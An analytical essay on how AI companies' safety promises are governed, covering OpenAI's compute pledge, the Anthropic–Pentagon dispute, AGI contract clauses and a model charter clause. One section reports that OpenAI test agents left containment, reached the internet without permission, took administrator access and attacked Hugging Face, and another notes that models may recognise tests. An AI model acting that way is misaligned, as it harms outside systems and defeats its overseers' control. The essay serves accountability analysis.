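By most accounts, OpenAI did not give its Superalignment team the 20 percent of computing power it had promised. In May 2024 Fortune, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, reported that the team never came close to that share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sutskever resigned that month. Leike followed within days, writing publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that a handful of other safety staff left after them, and that a group of current and former employees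 then complained publicly about the company's culture.

These claims come from unnamed sources and a departing manager, not from an audit, and research teams usually think they need more chips. But OpenAI could easily have refuted the claims by publishing its chip allocation, and it has not done so.

Five US senators asked Altman that July whether OpenAI would honour the pledge. He answered on social media that the company was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". OpenAI had kept the 20 percent figure by broadening what it covered, from research on controlling superintelligence to anything the company might call safety, which could include filtering harmful content from ChatGPT.

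The executives who allocated the chips also decided what the pledge meant, and no one else had a right to see the allocation records. There is little sign that the board intervened, though in the crucial months it was being rebuilt after the failed firing, and Sutskever, the director closest to the project, had lost his seat. Leike's complaint would have been much easier to dismiss if OpenAI had promised only to take alignment seriously, because journalists and senators would have had no figure to ask about.

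### The summer of 2026

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people far below the board were responsible for applying the promise. The PBC's directors must put the mission first on safety issues, but as far as anyone knows, that summer's important decisions never reached them.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, so it ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The table combines OpenAI's account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with the sequence of events that Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, pieced together from the company's disclosures.

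| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What they decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 26 | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No shutdown |
| June 27 | A security alert led staff to agents in a cyber evaluation | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
| July 5 to 7 | Agents had gained administrator access to an internal service and their activity had crashed it | Partial repairs, then the tests resumed |
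| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own |
| July 19 to 21 | An alert led investigators to the agents, and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI began stopping tests, told Hugging Face and went public |
| July 23 to 29 | The investigation continued | OpenAI shut down the research models, stopped training, and found one last copy still running |

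OpenAI's explanation is mostly that information was not passed on. The leaders who handled the July 5 problem did not know about the message board that a team had noticed in May, so they treated a containment failure as a fault in one piece of software. OpenAI says the monitors that read its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if they had been running on these tests. It has since promised clearer rules about when to escalate a concern and "who can stop a run or approve restarting it". Presumably the old rules were unclear on that point, which would help explain why the decision on June 27 fell to whoever was on call.

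OpenAI described the missed warnings differently in two documents released on the same day. In its August 26 summary, it admitted a mistake, writing that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Its technical report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), uses "could have", which describes only a possibility. With several states investigating, lawyers may have cared about that difference.

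Critics such as Nguyen and colleagues blame people at OpenAI, who they say set the goals, loosened the rules and chose to carry on. They count 64 days between the first warning and the discovery of the last running copy. They object to calling the agents "rogue" and argue that there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. They are right about responsibility, because people who loosen the rules are answerable for what the agents then do, even if nobody told the agents to do it. Their point about control is more doubtful. OpenAI could switch its models off, but that ability was of little use for more than a week because the company didn't know it had a reason to use it.

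The most damaging claim comes from a New York Times report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). According to the report, two employees had told top executives that new models lacked proper monitoring during tests, and the executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that OpenAI could release its models on time. This would be a safety decision made for commercial reasons, which the restructuring agreements were supposed to prevent. However, the rule in the certificate applies to the PBC's directors, and most executives are not directors. Altman is both, but the quoted passage does not name the executives who replied.

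Not For Private Gain adds that an OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and that the company's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack. It acknowledges that Anthropic's and Meta's models had got into other organisations' systems during tests. It describes OpenAI's case as the most serious, partly because OpenAI's models defeated the barriers, whereas the other two companies' models escaped through a contractor's configuration mistakes.

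Outsiders who have examined OpenAI's decisions have had to rely mostly on what the company disclosed. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI brought in, studied how the models behaved. Nguyen and colleagues point out that METR's report did not cover how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI had run its investigation. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), members of Congress asked OpenAI to release its logs and a timeline by August 24.

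In early October OpenAI fired three of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of violations of its rules on handling information. OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or to the incident. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. The third, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they never finished doing so.

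The public evidence doesn't show who is right. The three wrote that their colleagues were now afraid to speak up. If that is true, the effect on safety is similar whether or not OpenAI had good grounds, because employees who object are one of the few quick checks on a company that mostly judges itself.

### What the Safety and Security Committee is known to have done

The best evidence that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) uses its powers is the testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, on May 12, 2026, in Musk's trial. He told the jury that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also caused other delays by asking for more data before a final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

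Kolter's sworn testimony is evidence that the SSC does more than receive reports. The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones, because executives who expect hard questions usually prepare better answers. But Kolter did not say in that passage which models he meant, what was wrong with them, how long they were delayed or what changed before their release. The absence of pushback could mean that OpenAI's executives respect the committee, or that the committee had never asked them to give up much.

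By coincidence, May 12 was also the day on which an OpenAI agent left the first note on the improvised message board.

It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the May sighting, the June alert or the decision to resume tests in July. As Kolter described it, the committee's record is about releases, and the prototype was never going to be released. The committee might have done its usual work perfectly and so still missed the most serious incident of the year.

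The SSC's part in the aftermath is clearer. OpenAI (2026) announced in its first statement, on July 21, that the SSC was overseeing the review and that the company was regularly briefing the committee on new controls, which it had imposed "at the cost of research velocity". OpenAI later promised to give the completed review to the committee and to its internal Safety Advisory Group. It has not published anything the SSC concluded, required or rejected. The long pause in training that summer may have been the committee's decision, or management may have decided on it alone and told the committee afterwards.

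CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Giving up a release is a real sacrifice, and OpenAI deserves credit for it. Here too, though, it is unclear whether the SSC or Altman made the decision. If the SSC forced OpenAI to wait, the decision would be the strongest evidence so far that the restructuring agreements work, whereas a decision by Altman would show only that he was cautious at the time.

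Altman told the UN Security Council on September 23 that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do so again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He also said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether estimated at 10 percent or 0.1 percent, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. Taken literally, rejecting any level of risk would stop OpenAI from training anything powerful, because nobody can show that the risk is zero. Requiring a strong case for human control could work as a rule if someone outside the company judged the case.

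### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's crisis began with a demand from a customer, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic had won a contract with the department worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Early in 2026, the department demanded that its AI suppliers allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department said it had no plans for either, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. It gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree.

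Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused the demand the day before the deadline, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to it. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might expose the military to sabotage or spying. Within hours, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. It said that its contract had similar limits, although the contract allowed use for all lawful purposes and relied heavily on existing law to define those limits.

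The contract itself was a small loss. Anthropic's sales were running at about $14 billion a year at the time:

$200 million ÷ $14 billion ≈ 1.4 percent

The designation was a much bigger threat, because it could drive away every company that also worked for the military. Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, but its revenue still reached about $17 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic took a serious risk when it refused, though it could afford the eventual cost. This is only a partial answer to Sarah Kreps's question of what happens when the public benefit becomes costly.

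In August a federal court in California ruled that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, however, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another version, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

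Researchers usually consider a model safer if its developer can restrict or correct it after delivery, because the developer can then respond when something goes wrong. A general who depends on the model sees that same control as a risk, because the supplier could switch the model off in a war. Keeping AI companies in control of what they sell therefore makes the model safer by the researchers' standard but not by the general's.

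Anthropic's refusal rested mainly on its contract terms. Amodei wrote that the two uses had never been in the company's contracts with the department, so he was declining to change an existing arrangement. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms ordinarily buys from someone else, which is partly why the designation looked to Anthropic like a punishment. In public, Amodei defended the limits by saying that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that today's AI was not reliable enough to run weapons without human control. The second reason concerns safety in a fairly ordinary engineering sense, and it could stop applying as models become more reliable.

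As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic could openly give up revenue for the sake of humanity. But its legal purpose, "responsible development" for humanity's long-term benefit, would also have supported the opposite decision. Amodei has long argued that democracies need the best AI to defend themselves, and a board that agreed with him could have called it responsible to give the military whatever it lawfully asked for. The two rulings were reportedly based on speech and security, so neither court appears to have needed the purpose clause. There is also no public sign that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, took part in Anthropic's decision.

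Amodei had much clearer guidance from the contract limits. "Fully autonomous" has a reasonably settled meaning, since Pentagon rules define an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. "Mass surveillance" is less clearly defined. The government can legally buy large amounts of data about Americans' movements and web browsing, and analysing it with Claude might or might not count. Even so, both limits concern a specific use, and a company can tell fairly well whether it has agreed to permit it.

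In the same week as the Pentagon's deadline, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and gave up its promise to pause development regardless of what competitors did. It dropped this broad commitment under market pressure, though it refused to drop two far narrower limits under a threat from the US government. Anthropic lost a customer by keeping those limits, but it might have lost its place among the leading laboratories by pausing.

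## Whether a charter could define safety more tightly

Anthropic's two military limits were narrow enough for its executives to apply under pressure, and a certificate of incorporation could contain limits just as narrow. OpenAI and Microsoft have already had to define "AGI", a term as vague as "safe", in their contracts, because billions of dollars depended on its meaning.

### AGI in the Microsoft contracts

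When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI technologies", so the two companies needed to know when OpenAI had built AGI. Their contract, which became public as an exhibit in Musk's trial, defined AGI in almost the same words as the OpenAI Charter, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had built such a system. Microsoft's rights therefore depended on OpenAI's judgment, even though OpenAI would gain by ending them.

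In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI would be considered to have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

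The profit test was easier to check than the Charter's wording because accountants can count profits. But it asked whether the systems had the "ability" to generate those profits, which is a forecast. It also had little to do with intelligence. Apple earns about $100 billion a year, mostly from phones, and an AI that did brilliant science might never have qualified if OpenAI gave it away free. The test did protect investors well, because they would keep their rights until OpenAI could afford to pay them in full. If an AI company and its investors defined "safe" between themselves, they might likewise choose a definition that protects the investors.

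In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep its share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that the companies had not published a definition of AGI, the panel's criteria or its members' names.

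The panel also could act only after OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. That protected Microsoft from a false claim but gave nobody a way to establish that OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it. An outside judge of safety would need the power to start a review without waiting for the company, because a company has little reason to announce that its model is dangerous.

The panel arrangement lasted six months. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies. These still appear to be the terms in early December.

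| Terms | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What an outsider could check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 contract | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | Very little; the contract was secret until 2026 |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI | Profits already earned, but not "ability" |
| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Whether the companies had announced a finding |
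| April 2026 | Nothing depends on it | Nobody | The end dates, but not the size of the cap |

The companies solved their problem by replacing the term "AGI" with fixed dates. Dates can settle who owes what, but setting one doesn't make a model safe. OpenAI also used the term more freely once no money depended on it. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, Greg Brockman told reporters "I think we’re there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

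Other industries have made vague triggers precise while still serving their original purpose. Insurers sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster happens. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* describes a five-year legal fight over what one such arrangement covered after a 2008 hurricane. Newer bonds often depend on something easy to observe, such as wind speed at a particular place. These bonds may pay the insurer nothing after a destructive storm with moderate winds, but investors and insurers accept that mismatch to avoid court disputes.

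A precise trigger helps outsiders only if they can read it. Amazon has committed $35 billion to OpenAI and can be required to pay it within five business days if OpenAI reaches an undisclosed milestone. GeekWire found that the companies had blacked out the milestone's definition in the public filing, so presumably only they can tell whether OpenAI has reached it.

### The case for leaving "safe" open

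People who write a certificate can't foresee every danger. OpenAI's founders, who worried in 2015 about one company controlling AGI, could hardly have written a rule about teenagers confiding in chatbots, or about test agents leaving each other notes on an improvised message board. A list of dangers can even make things worse, since courts sometimes infer that anything missing from it was left out on purpose. An open word such as "safe" at least covers dangers nobody has thought of yet.

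The economists Oliver Hart, Sanford Grossman and John Moore argued that most contracts are incomplete because nobody can specify what should happen in every situation. It therefore matters who has the right to decide in the situations a contract doesn't cover. On this view, a company's founders should spend less effort on defining "safe" and more on choosing the people who will interpret it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee both fit this approach.

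A precise target also encourages people to meet it without achieving its purpose. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for easily measured work can lead people to neglect the rest of their job, so weak rewards are sometimes better. An AI company might tune its model to the test, and a capable model might recognise the test by itself.

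OpenAI's latest proposal illustrates the problem. On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that always had to choose between ten equally likely next words would have a perplexity of 10, and a lower score is better. But perplexity doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. Further training can make a model much better at cyberattacks without improving its score, and a company could give a model better tools while keeping its score above a limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or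 what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

The last argument for open wording is that certificates are hard to amend. Anthropic revised its safety framework five times in 2026. If each revision had needed a stockholder vote, the company might have spent much of the year bound by tests it knew were out of date. Directors who released a dangerous model could also defend themselves by pointing out that it had passed an outdated test.

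### The case for defining it

The argument about incomplete contracts is the strongest of these, but it depends on who holds the right to decide. In 1997 Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny applied the theory to private prisons, arguing that when a contract can't specify quality, a contractor who keeps the savings has too strong an incentive to cut costs at the expense of quality. The same reasoning suggests that leaving "safe" loosely defined is fairly low-risk when the people who interpret it gain nothing from a lax reading. Anthropic's trustees nearly fit that description, but they don't decide what to release. At OpenAI, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company they supervise.

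Tight wording lets outsiders check a promise without trusting whoever interprets it. It also helps directors who want to refuse profitable business. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a negotiator can gain strength by giving up the freedom to concede. A director with discretion over a release must explain to angry investors why she blocked it, but if the certificate forbids the release, she can tell them she has no choice.

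A specific clause is also harder for a later board to reinterpret. Altman broadened OpenAI's pledge of computing power for superalignment research in just a social media post, whereas a change to a certificate would at least be on the public record.

Founders can use both kinds of wording. European drinking-water law requires water to be "wholesome and clean", which covers unlisted contaminants, and also sets numerical limits for known contaminants such as lead. A certificate could likewise combine a broad duty to prevent serious harm with a few precise prohibitions. If it made clear that the prohibitions were only a minimum, courts would have little reason to read them as a complete list.

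Delaware law also reduces the problem of outdated tests. Section 102 of its corporation statute lets most provisions of a certificate depend on facts outside it, including another body's decision, if the certificate makes clear how those facts take effect. So the certificate could name the harm and the consequence, and leave the test to an outside body that can revise it without a stockholder vote.

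### What scholars have proposed

The British Academy's *Principles for Purposeful Business* (2019), from a programme led by the Oxford professor Colin Mayer, proposed that company law require directors to state their company's purpose and show commitment to it. Directors of companies that perform important public functions would owe especially high duties to the public. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita objected to the broader movement for this kind of governance in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020). They argued that directors have strong incentives to favour stockholders whatever they say, and that relying on their goodwill could delay regulation. This is a serious objection to a broad purpose such as "responsible development", but it has less force against a flat prohibition, which doesn't depend on what directors want.

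Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung considered what such a prohibition might measure in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold limits the chance of a harm, as the nuclear safety goals do, while a capability threshold limits a model's abilities. They think risk thresholds are better in principle, but nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably enough to base decisions mainly on them. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mostly on the capability thresholds. A certificate that stated an acceptable risk would at least give outsiders something to compare a company's capability thresholds with.

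*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) proposes a system of outside assurance. A government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them, and every AI company would have to hire one. The danger is that companies would hire the most lenient regulator.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The result is encouraging, though a chimney's emissions are easier to recheck than whether a model would resist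 human control.

Existing outside checks on AI are weaker than this. Constantin's September article reports that the American government's review of models before release is voluntary and explicitly does not count as clearance, and that the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies dropped a deal to test each other's models after it had reached the contracts stage. Competitors would have the expertise to test each other, but each would have reasons to exaggerate the other's faults, or to understate them in return for the same treatment.

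Another option is to let more people sue. In Delaware, only stockholders with large enough holdings can enforce a public benefit corporation's (PBC's) balancing duty. The Model Benefit Corporation Legislation, a template that many other states have adapted, lets a company name other people or groups who may sue to enforce its public benefit. An AI company could name a university or a consumer group. Companies fear nuisance suits, and Musk's case shows that a competitor may be willing to sue. A company could reduce that risk by naming a single plaintiff and allowing it to seek court orders but not damages. Judges would still have to assess difficult technical evidence.

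Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would give more to people who can already sue. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposed that when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk. Suppose a model caused $10 million of damage, and releasing it had created a one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster:

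$10 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $1 billion

The company would then pay about 100 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the harm, so legislators might have to act first. Courts would also need a credible estimate of the chance of disaster, and experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration, and no company has adopted it. It covers one harm, a model breaking into other people's computers.

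> 1. The company has no power to release a model, directly or through an affiliate, without a certificate from an independent assessor.
> 2. The assessor may certify a model only if tests show, with 95 percent confidence, that the model, with its release safeguards running, breaks into decoy computer systems in fewer than one in 1,000 trials.
> 3. A panel with no financial interest in the company chooses the assessor, pays it from a fund the company provides, and publishes the rules for the tests.
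> 4. The company must publish the certificate ten business days before release. If the assessor later cancels it, the company must withdraw the model within 24 hours.
> 5. These rules do not limit the directors' wider duty to prevent serious harm. The panel holds one share, which pays no dividend, and nobody may change these rules, by merger or otherwise, without the panel's consent.

The clause covers all five questions. The harm is unauthorised access to computers, the measure is break-ins per trial, and the threshold is one in 1,000. The assessor decides, and if the result is bad, the company can't release the model. The clause includes the words "by merger or otherwise" because Delaware courts have sometimes allowed a merger to remove rights that an ordinary amendment could not.

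Suppose a company wants to release a model in April and has a $2 billion contract waiting for it. In each trial the assessor gives the model an ordinary task and leaves a decoy system within reach. A model that broke in exactly once per 1,000 trials on average would have this chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a break-in:

0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05, or 5 percent

A clean run of 3,000 trials is therefore just enough for 95 percent confidence.

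The model breaks into the decoy twice in 3,000 trials. The company's executives point out that this rate, one in 1,500, is better than the limit. But a model exactly at the limit would do that well or better about 42 percent of the time by luck, so the assessor refuses the certificate. A PBC's ordinary balancing duty would have let the directors weigh the contract against the risk and release the model anyway. This clause forbids the release, and the directors can show the customer why. The company retrains the model, which then passes 3,000 new trials without a break-in. The company publishes the certificate and releases the model in May.

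The clause has worked so far, but the second result may not mean much. If retraining changed nothing and the model was still exactly at the limit, it had a 5 percent chance of passing. A company that made a trivial change and tried ten times would have a much better chance of passing at least once:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40, or 40 percent

The panel would need a rule for when a retrained model counts as a new one. Otherwise the company could keep testing until a model passed by chance.

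The threshold is also less strict than it looks. If customers gave the model a million tasks a day, each as tempting as the trials, a model at the limit would break into 1,000 systems a day. Most real tasks would be far less tempting, but nobody would know by how much. To demonstrate a limit of one in a million directly, testers would need about 3 million trials without a break-in, and even those would show little if the model could tell it was being tested.

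The clause also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that was mainly responsible. Requiring a certificate before testing would be circular, since the company needs the tests to get the certificate. A better rule for that stage would require an outside engineer to inspect the test environment and confirm that the monitors are running before anyone switches the model on.

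The model might also help someone make a biological weapon. Only the general duty in the fifth rule would cover that, and it is as vague as the promises companies make now. The customer with the $2 billion contract might buy from a less careful competitor while the company retrained the model, a problem that only a law applying to every developer would solve.

### Who could enforce it

The clause denies the company the power to release an uncertified model, rather than telling directors to be careful, and this affects who can sue. Section 124 of Delaware's corporation statute lets a stockholder ask a court to stop a company from acting beyond its powers. Delaware's attorney general can also go to court to stop unauthorised business. A stockholder would probably need only one share, as for a suit over a missing public benefit report. The panel could therefore sue with its single share, and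 perhaps so could a body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. No court appears to have ruled on such a clause, and a company would surely argue that the clause merely restates the balancing duty.

A stockholder would need to prove only that the company was about to release a model and had not published a certificate, regardless of what the directors knew or intended. The ten-day notice matters because a court can stop a release much more easily than it can undo one, particularly if the company plans to publish the model's weights.

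Someone whose computer the model attacked still could not enforce the clause unless she owned a share. A company could partly fill that gap by making the same promise in a contract with a state attorney general. But in the California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI, even the promise to keep the company's headquarters in the state is subject to the directors' fiduciary duties. A release rule should not have that exception, because it would let directors argue that their duty to stockholders required them to release the model.
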